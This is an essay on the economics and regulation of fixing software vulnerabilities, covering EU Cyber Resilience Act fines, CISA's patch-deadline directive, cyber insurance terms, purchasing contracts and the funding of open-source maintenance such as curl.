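Authorities can fine a vendor up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the main security and reporting duties. They can also order it to withdraw or recall a product. They can't fine small firms for missing the 24-hour deadline, and they can't fine the organisations that support open-source projects at all.

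A fine adds a term to the vendor's decision rule. The vendor now fixes a flaw when

*(s × p × N × L) + (d × F) > C*

Here *d* is the chance that the authorities find and punish a breach of the duty, and *F* is the size of the fine. At a 1.4 percent chance of attack, the vendor in the example expected to lose only $28,000 of its own money, so it wouldn't pay $200,000 for a repair. With a $2 million fine, it would pay for the repair if the chance of punishment were above 8.6 percent.

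Unlike liability, the fine does not depend on *p*. A vendor can owe it even if nobody attacks the product, so fines can get vendors to fix flaws that look unlikely to matter. They can also lead to wasteful repairs. Suppose a shortage of engineers raises the cost of the fix to $400,000, while users still expect to lose $280,000 without it. The fix would now cost more than it saves users, but a vendor facing a 10 percent chance of a $5 million fine, or an expected fine of $500,000, would pay for it anyway. The engineers would then be unavailable to fix more dangerous flaws. Regulators could avoid this by applying the phrase "in relation to the risk" and accepting that some repairs should wait.

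### CISA's deadlines for federal agencies

The United States has set much more precise deadlines, but they bind operators instead of vendors. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive issued on 10 June, applies only to civilian agencies of the federal executive branch. CISA issued it partly because of the risk that AI will shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks.

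An agency has to answer four questions about each flaw. Can outsiders reach the affected machine over a public network? Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue? Can an attacker reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting it? Would the attacker gain partial or total control? CISA publishes answers to the last three for every CVE, so the agency mainly has to know which of its machines are exposed.

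CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of answers, which fit into a smaller table:

| Exposed? | Automatable? | Not in KEV, partial control | Not in KEV, total control | In KEV, partial control | In KEV, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days + forensics |
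| Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + forensics |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days + forensics |

"Forensics" means the agency must also check whether an intruder has already broken in. Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, explains that CISA recommends collecting evidence before patching, because data in a computer's memory disappears when the computer shuts down. Under the guidance, the agency would finish a report within 72 hours.

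The table sets a three-day deadline in five cases, although some summaries say it applies only to flaws that meet all four criteria. One of the five is a flaw that is exposed, automatable and gives total control but isn't in the KEV catalogue, meaning CISA has not listed any attack that uses it.

At the other extreme, "fix on system upgrade" means the agency can wait until the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. This tier has no fixed deadline, and it includes some flaws that would give an attacker total control.

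#### When the clock starts

The deadline runs in calendar days from when CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue or when the agency finds it on a machine, whichever comes first. An agency therefore can't wait for CISA to list a flaw its scanner has already found. Agencies report their scan results through a shared dashboard, and those that can't do so automatically must file by hand every two weeks.

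The deadline can also change. Suppose an agency finds an unlisted flaw on a public server that would give an attacker total control, although attackers can't automate the attack. The agency has 14 days to fix it. If it takes the server off the internet, the flaw moves to the "next upgrade" tier. This makes sense if the server doesn't need to be public, because disconnecting it removes much of the danger at once. But the flaw may then remain unfixed for years, and an intruder who gets into the network another way could still use it. If attackers start exploiting the flaw elsewhere and CISA adds it to the catalogue, the agency again gets a 14-day deadline.

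Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the full timetable, but CISA began setting short deadlines for individual flaws almost immediately. ENKVA's security newsletter *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026) covers the first week. On 10 June, Oracle released an emergency patch for a flaw in its PeopleSoft business software that attackers had already begun exploiting. CISA listed the flaw on 12 June and required a fix by 15 June. It allowed two weeks for a Cisco flaw that attackers could exploit only after logging in. In late October, CISA set another short deadline, this time for exploited flaws in PHP, as DiMolfetta reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (2026).

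The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch. This gap is most awkward when the deadline runs from an agency's own discovery of a flaw, because the vendor may not have begun work on a repair. Even Canonical, which has sped up its kernel updates, takes two weeks to test a kernel release. An agency without a patch may have to disconnect the machine or ask CISA for help. When a patch does exist, three days leave little time to check that it won't cause an outage.

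AI will also affect the answers to the four questions, because attacks that once needed a skilled person to adapt each step may become easy to automate. If CISA updates its answers, the deadline for fixing an exposed flaw that gives total control but is not in the KEV catalogue would drop from 14 days to three, and the deadline for a similar flaw on an internal machine would change from "next upgrade" to 60 days. Otherwise, agencies will be using deadlines based on what attackers could do before AI.

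Sistany agrees with CISA that agencies must set priorities, but he objects to this way of ranking flaws. Exposure, automation and a KEV listing all measure how likely outsiders are to find and use a flaw, so a serious design error in an unexposed system goes to the bottom of the list. Because the criteria are public, attackers can also work out which kinds of flaws agencies are likely to leave unfixed.

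### What triggers each duty

Sistany's main legal argument is that no rule requires a vendor to act just because it knows about a flaw. In his view, every duty on vendors begins only when somebody exploits the flaw, so a vendor can find a vulnerability, rate it, decide not to fix it and never tell anyone.

He is right about the CRA duties now in force. The European Union's *Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), the relevant article of the act, applies to an actively exploited flaw that the manufacturer "becomes aware of". The duty depends partly on what the vendor knows, but a vendor that knows of an unexploited flaw has nothing to report.

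Sistany's claim does not hold for the duties that start in December 2027. He accepts that these apply without any attack, but he describes them as duties to have and follow a process, not to fix a particular flaw before a particular release. That is true of some, such as the duty to have a policy for receiving reports. But the European Union (2024) put the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities among the requirements for the product itself. If a vendor's scanner confirms a flaw that attackers could use in practice, and the vendor ships the product without fixing it, the product doesn't comply, however good the vendor's procedures are. The act also requires vendors to take corrective action immediately if they know, or have reason to believe, that a product already on the market doesn't meet the requirements.

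The wording leaves vendors some room to argue. The act defines "exploitable" but not "known", so a court may have to decide whether a vendor knows about a flaw that an AI scanner has reported but no engineer has confirmed. Vendors also apply the product requirements based on their own risk assessments, so a vendor that wants to release on time could conclude that a flaw would be too hard to exploit in practice.

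Sistany is more convincing when he argues that a regulator can enforce a duty only if it can see what triggers it. An exploited flaw leaves victims, but an unexploited one may appear only in the vendor's issue tracker. Under the CRA, authorities can demand internal documents when they need them to assess a product. They could compare the date engineers confirmed a flaw with the release date, but they would first need a reason to investigate that vendor. CISA has less of this problem because it required agencies to report their scan results before it attached deadlines to them. Sistany calls CISA's directive the only rule he examined that makes an organisation fix a flaw because its own records show the flaw exists. Whether vendors would respond to such a rule by looking less hard for flaws is a separate question.

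The EU's NIS2 directive sets duties for operators of important services, such as hospitals and energy companies. Article 21 requires them to manage security risks, including by handling vulnerabilities, whether or not an attack has happened. It does not set a deadline for any individual flaw. The main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Who must act | Trigger | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA, since September 2026 | Vendors | Learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw | Report it |
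| CRA, from December 2027 | Vendors | Knowing of an exploitable flaw before sale | Fix it before sale |
| CRA, from December 2027 | Vendors | Learning of a flaw during the support period | Fix it without delay, in relation to the risk |
| PLD | Vendors | A defect causing covered harm | Pay compensation |
| NIS2, Article 21 | Operators of important services | Providing a covered service | Manage vulnerabilities |
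| BOD 26-04 | US civilian agencies | A KEV listing or the agency's own discovery | Fix it by the deadline for its tier |

A compliance specialist argued to Sistany that even the reporting duty might lead to repairs, because a vendor that fixes the flaws it finds can avoid a rushed 24-hour report later. Sistany agrees that this gives vendors an incentive, but thinks it mainly changes which flaws they fix first. They would hurry to repair shallow flaws that outsiders are likely to find and leave the deeper ones for later. He concedes that the incentive would extend to deeper flaws if AI made those easy for outsiders to find. Vendors would then have a reason to fix all of them at once, but would have the same number of engineers.

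### Spending on what auditors check

A legal duty can raise a firm's security budget without getting many more flaws fixed. An auditor can easily check that a firm owns a scanner, has a written policy and holds a signed record of each decision to postpone a repair, but checking whether the firm postponed the right repairs is much harder. Managers who expect the audit to cover paperwork have a reason to spend money on it.

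Suppose a vendor has 400 confirmed flaws and $400,000 to spend. It could pay engineers $10,000 per flaw to fix 40 of them, or pay compliance staff $1,000 per flaw to document why all 400 can wait. Only the repairs would make customers safer, but they would leave 360 flaws undocumented, while the paperwork would give the vendor a complete file to show an auditor. Sistany warns that vendors may document flaws instead of fixing them, because documentation is the cheapest response to a backlog and the only one that outsiders can readily see.

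Security teams can make the problem worse by measuring their work badly. A team that reports how many flaws it has found looks more productive each time it buys another scanner, even if it fixes no more than before. Sistany recommends that teams instead report release coverage, the share of known flaws fixed before shipping. AI makes his advice more urgent because it lets a team multiply its findings very quickly.

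Vendors' incentive to fix flaws depends on what the assessor has to check. Under the CRA, most vendors may assess their own products, although makers of some sensitive ones, such as firewalls, need an outside assessor. An assessor who chooses a sample of confirmed flaws and tests whether they are still in the product would give vendors more reason to fix them than one who only asks to see the vulnerability policy, since that would reward vendors for writing the policy well.

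Paperwork can be useful. An operator can't patch a machine it has forgotten it owns, so a rule that forces it to list its machines may prevent attacks. A legal duty can also help a security manager whose requests for more engineers have failed, because the manager can tell the board that the firm will break the law if it doesn't hire them.

#### Certificates based on old assumptions

A vendor can meet a demanding certification standard while leaving flaws in its product. Under the Common Criteria, evaluators score the effort an attack would take, including time and expertise. If exploiting a flaw would take a more capable attacker than the certificate covers, they call it a residual vulnerability, and the product can still pass.

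This makes sense as long as the scores are accurate, since no product can withstand every possible attacker. But AI has reduced the time and expertise that many attacks require. An evaluator who decided in 2024 that a flaw would take a specialist several months to exploit might reach a very different conclusion today. Sistany points out that certification bodies review a certificate when the product changes or the certificate expires, but not when attacks become easier. A buyer who relies on the certificate may therefore be trusting an outdated estimate.

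#### Attestation by federal suppliers

The US government has already tried a process-based rule for vendors and largely abandoned it. In 2022 the Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to use only software whose producers attested that they followed secure development practices. CISA later published a standard form that vendors signed to confirm practices such as protecting the systems where they built their code and checking for vulnerabilities before release. The form didn't show how many known flaws remained in the product.

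In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-05, which withdrew the government-wide attestation requirement. It argued that the policy had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still ask suppliers for the attestation form, but they can choose their own checks based on risk. A vendor may therefore have to attest for one agency but not for another.

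The withdrawal removed paperwork but did not add a duty to fix anything. If the old form did little for security, agencies have lost little. But the government could also use the signed statements to hold a vendor responsible for lying about its practices, and it now has fewer of those statements. BOD 26-04 may put new pressure on suppliers, because CISA told agencies to review their contracts. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services, has also told suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December.

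### Do mandates improve security?

The best evidence that compulsory spending buys less security than voluntary spending comes from American healthcare. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson, 2014) found that organisations that invested before a security failure, rather than after one, went on to fail less often. But the benefit was smaller when the organisation had been under outside pressure to invest. This would make sense if some organisations bought whatever satisfied a regulator. The pressure may still have been useful, because some organisations might otherwise have spent nothing.

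Certification can even attract the wrong firms. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman found that websites displaying a seal from the privacy company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. An easily obtained seal is most valuable to a site that has trouble winning customers' trust any other way. Edelman studied how websites treated their visitors, not how many flaws they had, so his result is a warning about lax certification but can't show how well the CRA's assessments will work.

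Deadlines for particular flaws have a somewhat better record. In 2024 the security-ratings company Bitsight reported that, among flaws it could observe from the internet, organisations took a median of about six months to fix those in the KEV catalogue and about 20 months to fix others. Most of these organisations had no duty to follow CISA's deadlines, so the catalogue seems to help partly because operators use it to decide what to fix first. The listed flaws are also more serious on average, so operators might have fixed many of them sooner anyway.

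Bitsight also found that federal agencies, which had to follow the deadlines, were more likely than other organisations to meet them. This comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of a mandate, but it is imperfect because agencies also get free scanning and reminders from CISA. The directive then in force required agencies to report their progress but, according to SecurityWeek, did not penalise missed deadlines, so fear of punishment can't explain the difference. Having to report to someone who checks may have been enough to make agencies more likely to comply.

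More recent figures show that most operators are far from meeting a three-day standard. Verizon found that the median time to fully fix a KEV flaw rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025, and that the share of these flaws that organisations left untouched rose from 12 to 16 percent. Between 60 and 70 percent were still open after a week, even at organisations with mature security programmes. Verizon's sample covers far more than federal agencies, so these figures can't show that the earlier directive failed. They do suggest that a private company that took CISA's new deadlines seriously would still struggle to meet them.

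## The case for insurance and purchasing contracts

CISA can set patching deadlines only for federal agencies. Without a new law, an insurer can set them for any company that wants its coverage, and a large customer can refuse to buy a product until the vendor fixes it. Insurance mostly puts pressure on operators, who buy cyber policies to cover the cost of attacks on their own systems, while purchasing contracts put pressure on vendors.

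### How an insurer could reward patching

Before selling a policy, an insurer can ask how quickly a company installs patches and turn it away if it is too slow. It can also charge careful companies less and exclude certain losses from coverage. While the policy runs, it can scan the company's public machines and warn it about unpatched flaws. The American insurer Coalition combines pricing with monitoring. Its *Policyholder Guidance for Critical PHP Vulnerabilities* lists an option called Vanishing Retention. Eligible policyholders that resolve the flaws shown in Coalition's monitoring tool can get a lower retention (the part of each loss they pay themselves) with every year they make no claim.

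Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay for most of the damage. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a company faces a 3 percent yearly chance of an attack that would cost it $1 million, and could cut that chance to 1 percent by spending $15,000 a year on faster patching. If it buys insurance with a $100,000 retention, it pays only the first $100,000 of the damage itself.

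| | Uninsured | Insured |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of faster patching | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Company's expected saving | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| Insurer's expected saving | None | $18,000 |
| Does the company patch faster? | Yes | No |

The insurer could solve this by offering a $15,000 discount for faster patching, which would leave the company $2,000 better off and the insurer $3,000 better off. A vendor's liability insurance creates the same problem. Lawsuits raise *s*, the share of the loss that the vendor bears, and insurance lowers it again unless careless vendors pay higher premiums.

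To set the right discount, though, the insurer has to know how much patching faster reduces the risk. With one year of claims, detecting even a difference as large as the one in the example would require following roughly 800 companies that patch quickly and 800 that don't. The companies that patch quickly probably do other things well too, such as keeping backups, so the insurer still couldn't be sure that patching caused the difference. Attackers may also have changed their methods by the time the insurer had an answer.

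Companies also often keep the details of attacks to themselves. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who handle breaches and found that lawyers often discourage investigators from writing a full report in case it becomes evidence in a lawsuit. The insurer may then pay a claim without learning which flaw let the attacker in.

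### Chubb's 45-day clock

The insurer Chubb shares the cost of late patching with policyholders in an unusually explicit way. Its Neglected Software Exploit Endorsement, an amendment to a standard cyber policy, gives policyholders a 45-day grace period to patch a flaw that has a CVE number and appears in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (Chubb, 2021). Chubb accepts that even a well-run company may need time to test a patch. If attackers use the flaw after the grace period, the policyholder bears part of the loss, and its share rises at 46, 90, 180 and 365 days.

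Chubb's factsheet gives no percentages, which vary between policies. With invented ones, and ignoring the retention, a $1 million loss might divide like this:

| When attackers use the unpatched flaw | Policyholder's share | Policyholder pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to day 45 | 0% | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Days 46 to 89 | 10% | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Days 90 to 179 | 25% | $250,000 | $750,000 |
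| Days 180 to 364 | 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Day 365 onwards | 80% | $800,000 | $200,000 |

Suppose attackers have a 2 percent chance of using the flaw during the first year and are equally likely to do so on any day. A company that never patches would expect to pay about $6,600 of that year's $20,000 expected loss, and $16,000 in the second year if the risk stayed the same. It would have a reason to install a patch that costs $5,000, but it could wait until day 45 to do so and still pay none of the loss.

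Chubb's grace period is a long time to leave a dangerous flaw open. AI models can turn a patch into an exploit within hours, and CISA gives agencies three days to fix the most urgent flaws. The median fix time that Verizon reports for known exploited flaws, 43 days, would fall just within the grace period. The endorsement therefore does more to discourage months of neglect than to speed up urgent patching.

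Insurance has an advantage over a rule that an auditor enforces. The policyholder loses money only if attackers use a flaw it left unpatched, so it has a reason to first patch the flaws they are most likely to use, and it gains nothing by writing a memo about the rest. However, the insurer has to work out afterwards which flaw the attackers used.

Chubb may add the endorsement for policyholders whose patch management is weak, so a company that patches well may avoid it. HeroDevs' *Cyber Insurance and End-of-Life Software* (2026) points out that the endorsement also applies to programs whose vendors have stopped supporting them. No patch exists for such a program, so it is unclear which share of the loss would apply. HeroDevs sells support for outdated software, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

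### When an answer on the form is wrong

Cottage Health, which runs hospitals in Southern California, was insured by Columbia Casualty, part of CNA. It had said on its application that it checked for patches every week and installed them within 30 days. In late 2013, the medical records of about 32,500 patients became available on the internet.

Columbia paid $4.125 million to settle the patients' lawsuit and more than $1 million in legal and emergency costs, but reserved the right to reclaim the money. Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016) alleges that Cottage ran software so old that patches for it no longer existed, and that the hospitals had no vulnerability scanner. The policy excluded any loss connected with a failure to "continuously implement" the practices described on the form. Columbia also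 asked the court to void the entire policy on the grounds that Cottage had given false answers.

Missing patches may have had little to do with the leak. Columbia Casualty said that a file server allowed anonymous logins and that patients' records appeared in Google searches. It also alleged that poor patching contributed. But if a court voided the policy over a false answer about patches, Cottage would lose its coverage even if no patch could have prevented the leak.

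Columbia first sued in May 2015. A federal judge dismissed the case in July because the policy required the two sides to try mediation or arbitration first, as Winston & Strawn's *Court Enforces ADR Provision in Dismissing Columbia Casualty's Declaratory Relief Suit* (2015) explains. Business Insurance (2015) noted that the judge had not considered whether the exclusion was acceptable. Mediation failed in February 2016, and Columbia sued again that May.

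A promise to install every patch within 30 days is harder to keep in 2026, when a single Microsoft release can contain 622 fixes. Many companies would have to admit to gaps if they answered truthfully about their patching. *Half Of Security Leaders Knowingly Leave Critical Flaws Open* (Hinton, 2026) covers a Chainguard survey in which 54 percent of security leaders said their organisations knowingly left serious flaws unpatched at least sometimes.

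Disputes like this one punish a false answer only after an attack. They encourage patching if whoever fills in the form tells the people who run the machines what the company has promised, which may not happen. An insurer is more likely to change behaviour if it checks the answers before selling the policy. HeroDevs reports that application forms had 20 to 30 questions before 2022 and now have 40 to 60, and that insurers now scan applicants' internet-facing machines. A scan can catch an unpatched web server but will miss most machines inside the company's network.

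### One flaw, ten thousand claims

An insurer can normally pay its clients' claims because they don't all make them in the same year. Cyber insurers have less of this protection, since thousands of their clients run the same programs.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million claim. It expects 100 claims, or $100 million. If attacks on different clients are independent, it will face no more than about 124 claims in 99 years out of 100. It could charge each client $12,500, collect $125 million and almost always have enough. But if all the risk comes from one shared flaw, attackers either leave every client alone or hit them all together:

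| | Independent attacks | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a typical year | About $100 million | None |
| Claims in the one-in-a-hundred year | About $124 million | $10 billion |
| Years of premiums needed to cover that year | 1 | 80 |

The second insurer would need access to nearly $10 billion at all times to be sure of paying its claims. If investors wanted a 5 percent yearly return for keeping that money available, each client would have to pay about $49,000 a year toward that return, although a client's expected claim is only $10,000. Most clients would refuse, so the insurer would limit what it covers.

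Real portfolios lie between these extremes, and insurers do set such limits. Chubb sells cover for "widespread events" with separate limits and retentions. These events include attacks on severe flaws in common software, whether or not a patch exists. Chubb's examples include NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. Snape reports in *Can cyber insurance survive the Mythos shock?* that Beazley, another insurer, has bought more than $1 billion of protection against losses that hit many clients together. Jeff Kulikowski of the insurer Westfield Specialty told Snape that cyber insurers can't easily spread risk across regions the way property insurers do, because clients everywhere depend on a few technology companies.

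Shared risk also gives the insurer an extra reason to care about patching. An operator ignores the harm that its unpatched machine can do to other companies, but an insurer that covers them all will pay for that harm. The insurer can therefore gain by paying one client to patch for the sake of the others. This incentive weakens when the insurer limits its cover for widespread events, because the clients then bear more of the loss.

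### Wordings and prices in 2026

The first response to Mythos Preview was about policy wording. In April, *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* (Garlick, 2026) quoted George Grimshaw of the insurance broker Clear Group, who thought insurers might start to exclude attacks that use AI. He also thought Lloyd's, the London insurance market, might ask for this exclusion across the whole market, as it had for war. Garlick adds that businesses might then need a separate scheme like those for terrorism and floods. Sam Cheshire of Gallagher, another broker, didn't expect Mythos to raise insurance prices soon.

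Excluding AI-enabled attacks from coverage would do little to encourage patching. A hospital can decide when to install a patch, but it can't control whether a criminal uses a model to write the exploit, and it may never find out. Excluding losses from flaws that the hospital neglected to patch would give it a much stronger reason to patch them.

Cyber insurance prices kept falling, by 7 percent worldwide and 3 percent in the United States in the last quarter of 2025, according to the broker Marsh (*Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4 Percent in Q4 2025*, 2026). *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that they fell another 4 percent worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, the thirteenth quarterly decline in a row, but were flat in the United States. S&P Global reported average cuts of 7 percent in Britain, and of 19 percent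 for companies there with revenues between £1 billion and £5 billion. On 6 October, Sellers (2026) observed in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* that warnings about Mythos from Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, had yet to affect cyber insurance prices.

These prices are weak evidence that the danger is small. Marsh attributes the general fall in commercial insurance prices to strong profits, new competitors and favourable terms for reinsurance, the cover that insurers buy for themselves. Cyber insurers may also have seen few extra claims so far, which would fit VulnCheck's finding that attackers use a stable share of published flaws. But the decline may be nearly over. In September, *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) noted that American insurers were paying out a growing share of their premiums in claims.

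Many companies may not know whether their policies cover AI losses. In *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September, Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND examined the policy documents that insurers file with American regulators. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes three groups of insurers: some exclude AI losses, a few expressly cover them, and most have policies that don't mention AI. A policyholder in the largest group may be covered but is more likely to end up in a dispute.

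The RAND study covers AI losses in general, including copyright claims and harm from chatbot mistakes, so most of it has little to do with patching. But it lists attacks on the same flaw in many AI systems and the use of AI to find vulnerabilities faster among the ways losses could pile up. Coalition's policies expressly cover some computer security failures that involve AI, while the insurer Berkley has filed an exclusion for nearly every use of AI. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) reports that John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

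Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are less worried about whether insurers can cover liability for AI. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they expect dedicated AI cover to grow the way cyber insurance grew from small beginnings into a $16.6 billion business in the United States. But insurers can sell a lot of cover without making their clients any safer.

### Have insurers improved security?

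In *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020), Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore described cyber insurance as a weak form of governance. Insurers paid more attention to procedures than to technical protections, rarely required basic security measures in their contracts and offered only small discounts for better security. Woods and Moore blamed competition, because an insurer that insists on a thorough inspection can lose the client to a rival with a shorter application form.

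A small discount may not persuade the company in the moral hazard example to patch faster. The company needs at least $13,000 to make faster patching worthwhile, but if its premium is $40,000, a 10 percent discount saves it only $4,000.

Josephine Wolff reached a similar conclusion in *Cyberinsurance Policy* (2022), a history of the business. She found that insurance had not improved cybersecurity, partly because insurers lacked good data on which precautions reduced losses. She wanted governments to help insurers collect that data.

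Insurers became stricter after a wave of claims from ransomware, malicious software that locks victims' files until they pay. According to Fitch ratings agency figures cited by HeroDevs, standalone cyber insurers' losses rose from an average of 42 percent of premiums in 2015 to 2019 to about 73 percent in 2020. Insurers then raised prices and began asking for evidence of protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Prices have since fallen, but HeroDevs says the tougher questions remain. In *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?*, written for the Casualty Actuarial Society, Weiss suggests that AI could force the next such change. If insurers again wait for heavy losses before they act, many clients will already have been attacked.

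Insurers also have better data than they used to. In 2023 the Marsh McLennan Cyber Risk Analytics Center compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that patched high-severity flaws within seven days were about half as likely to suffer an incident, but only 24 percent did so. According to HeroDevs, Coalition found that policyholders with even one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33 percent more likely to make a claim. Companies that patch late are probably careless in other ways too, so neither figure measures the effect of patching alone.

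Another of Coalition's figures suggests that warnings aren't enough. Before offering cover, it told 614 businesses about critical problems that they then chose not to fix. They suffered ransomware attacks in 2024 and lost $307 million in total, or about $500,000 each. The figure leaves out businesses that ignored the same advice and weren't attacked, so it doesn't measure how dangerous the unfixed problems were. Refusing to insure the businesses until they fixed the problems might have worked better, provided other insurers refused too.

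### What a buyer can demand from a vendor

Most of these insurance terms help get existing patches installed. To get vendors to write more patches, buyers can use purchasing contracts, where American courts generally expect businesses to divide the risk of financial loss. A buyer could set deadlines for patches, require prompt notice of attacks, and negotiate compensation if the vendor fails to meet these terms.

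Sistany suggests that buyers also ask vendors for their release coverage, the share of known flaws fixed before shipping, and for the scope and settings of the scans behind it. Buyers can do this before any harm occurs, while a lawsuit has to wait for it. No vendor currently reports release coverage, so insurers lack the figures they would need to base premiums on it, but a buyer can ask a vendor directly.

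The scope is essential. Suppose two products each contain 100 flaws, spread evenly through the code, and that a scan finds every flaw in the code it covers:

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code scanned | 100% | 10% |
| Flaws found | 100 | 10 |
| Flaws fixed before release | 60 | 9 |
| Release coverage | 60% | 90% |
| Flaws left in the product | 40 | 91 |

A buyer who saw only the release coverage would choose Vendor B, whose product has more than twice as many flaws left. The buyer should also ask for separate figures by severity, because a vendor can reach a high percentage by making only the easy repairs.

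A vendor could still lie, so the contract should give the buyer the right to test the product. Many software licences restrict such testing. The buyer could then run its own AI scan and ask the vendor to explain any serious flaw missing from the vendor's figures. The vendor needn't hand over a full list of unfixed flaws. Sistany points out that such a list would be more useful to an attacker than the source code, because the attacker wouldn't have to search for the flaws.

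### Which buyers can insist

A vendor will take these demands seriously if it could lose enough money by refusing. The vendor in the earlier examples expected to lose only $28,000 from a flaw that would cost $200,000 to fix. Suppose one customer's contract brings it $1 million in profit, and that customer threatens to leave unless the vendor fixes the flaw. The fix then pays for itself if the vendor thinks the chance that the customer would otherwise leave is more than about 17 percent.

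A big bank can make that threat, but a dentist's office usually has to accept the standard licence. Even large customers have limited power if they can't easily switch. Delta, one of the world's biggest airlines, had a contract with CrowdStrike that limited what it could recover. Anderson's point that software markets tend to have one big winner matters here because a buyer with no good alternative can't credibly threaten to leave.

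Small customers can benefit from a large one's bargaining. If a bank persuades a vendor to repair a flaw, the vendor will normally put the fix in the version it sells to everyone. A dentist's office then gets a safer product without negotiating, though it gets none of the compensation the bank may have secured. But each large customer may hope that another will do the bargaining, especially if the vendor charges more for better terms. Buyers could partly avoid this problem by negotiating together, as many American hospitals already do when they buy supplies.

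The US government has more buying power than almost any other customer. The Government Accountability Office puts federal spending on information technology at more than $100 billion a year. In BOD 26-04, CISA told agencies to review their contracts for changes needed to meet the directive's patching deadlines. An agency with three days to fix a flaw can't meet that deadline if its supplier takes a month to deliver the patch, so it has a strong reason to write a deadline for the supplier into the contract. Sistany considers this the fastest way to influence what vendors decide to fix before release, because it needs no new legislation.

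He may be expecting too much of the review. The directive sets deadlines for fixing flaws on machines that agencies already run and doesn't tell agencies to ask for release coverage, so they are most likely to ask for faster patches after release. A supplier with an existing contract can also demand a higher price for new terms, and if each agency writes its own terms, vendors may spend money on answering different questionnaires instead of on repairs. A standard clause used by several agencies would cost vendors less to follow and be harder to refuse.

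Purchasing contracts give companies little leverage over open-source projects. A company that downloads curl pays curl's maintainers nothing and has no purchase to cancel if they don't fix a flaw. It could demand fixes under a contract with a business that sells a supported version, as Canonical does with Ubuntu, but that business may depend on the same volunteers for the repair.

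## The case for paying to repair open-source software

Somebody has to pay the volunteers who maintain open-source software, or do the work for them, but liability and insurance give nobody much reason to do either. The Product Liability Directive exempts non-commercial projects, and insurers sell policies to the companies that run the code, not to the people who maintain it. When one company pays for a fix, it also protects every other user, including those who paid nothing.

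Suppose 100 companies rely on the same free library. A flaw in it exposes each of them to an expected loss of $20,000, and a fix costs $200,000. The fix would save them $2 million in total, ten times its price, but no single company would spend $200,000 to save $20,000. If they split the bill, each would pay $2,000. Each would do even better by letting the other 99 pay, which economists call free-riding.

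Daniel Stenberg has led curl for almost thirty years, the first 23 of them in his spare time, and now works on it full time. Apple has included curl in its operating systems since 2001. Stenberg (2026) writes that Apple has never sponsored the project or bought support, and that it has the right not to.

### From invented reports to real ones

In April 2019 curl began paying rewards for reports of vulnerabilities. In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), Stenberg described how AI-written reports of imaginary flaws were exhausting his team. One report, which he later showed in a talk, named a function that didn't exist and included a made-up record of a crash. The team asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, a Linux news site, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts the next day. In *The end of the curl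 bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg announced that the rewards would stop on 31 January.

Reports kept arriving after the payments stopped, and most were no longer nonsense. The share that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities recovered to about 15 or 16 percent, according to a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Many of the others described real bugs that weren't security problems. Stenberg wrote in *The Pressure* (2026) that by May the project was getting more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, and that he was spending almost all his days on them.

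A good report takes longer to handle than an obvious fake. In his 6 October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg estimated that understanding and judging each good report takes hours to days. Once the team has confirmed the flaw, fixing it is usually quick. If one report arrived every day and each took half a day to assess, assessment alone would fill three and a half days of somebody's week.

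In July 2026 curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. They announced that customers with paid support contracts would still get full service, which gave worried companies an obvious reason to buy one. Stenberg reports that no new customers signed up, and concludes that curl's commercial users weren't worried. But free-riding would produce the same result, because a worried company could still hope that somebody else would deal with any emergency.

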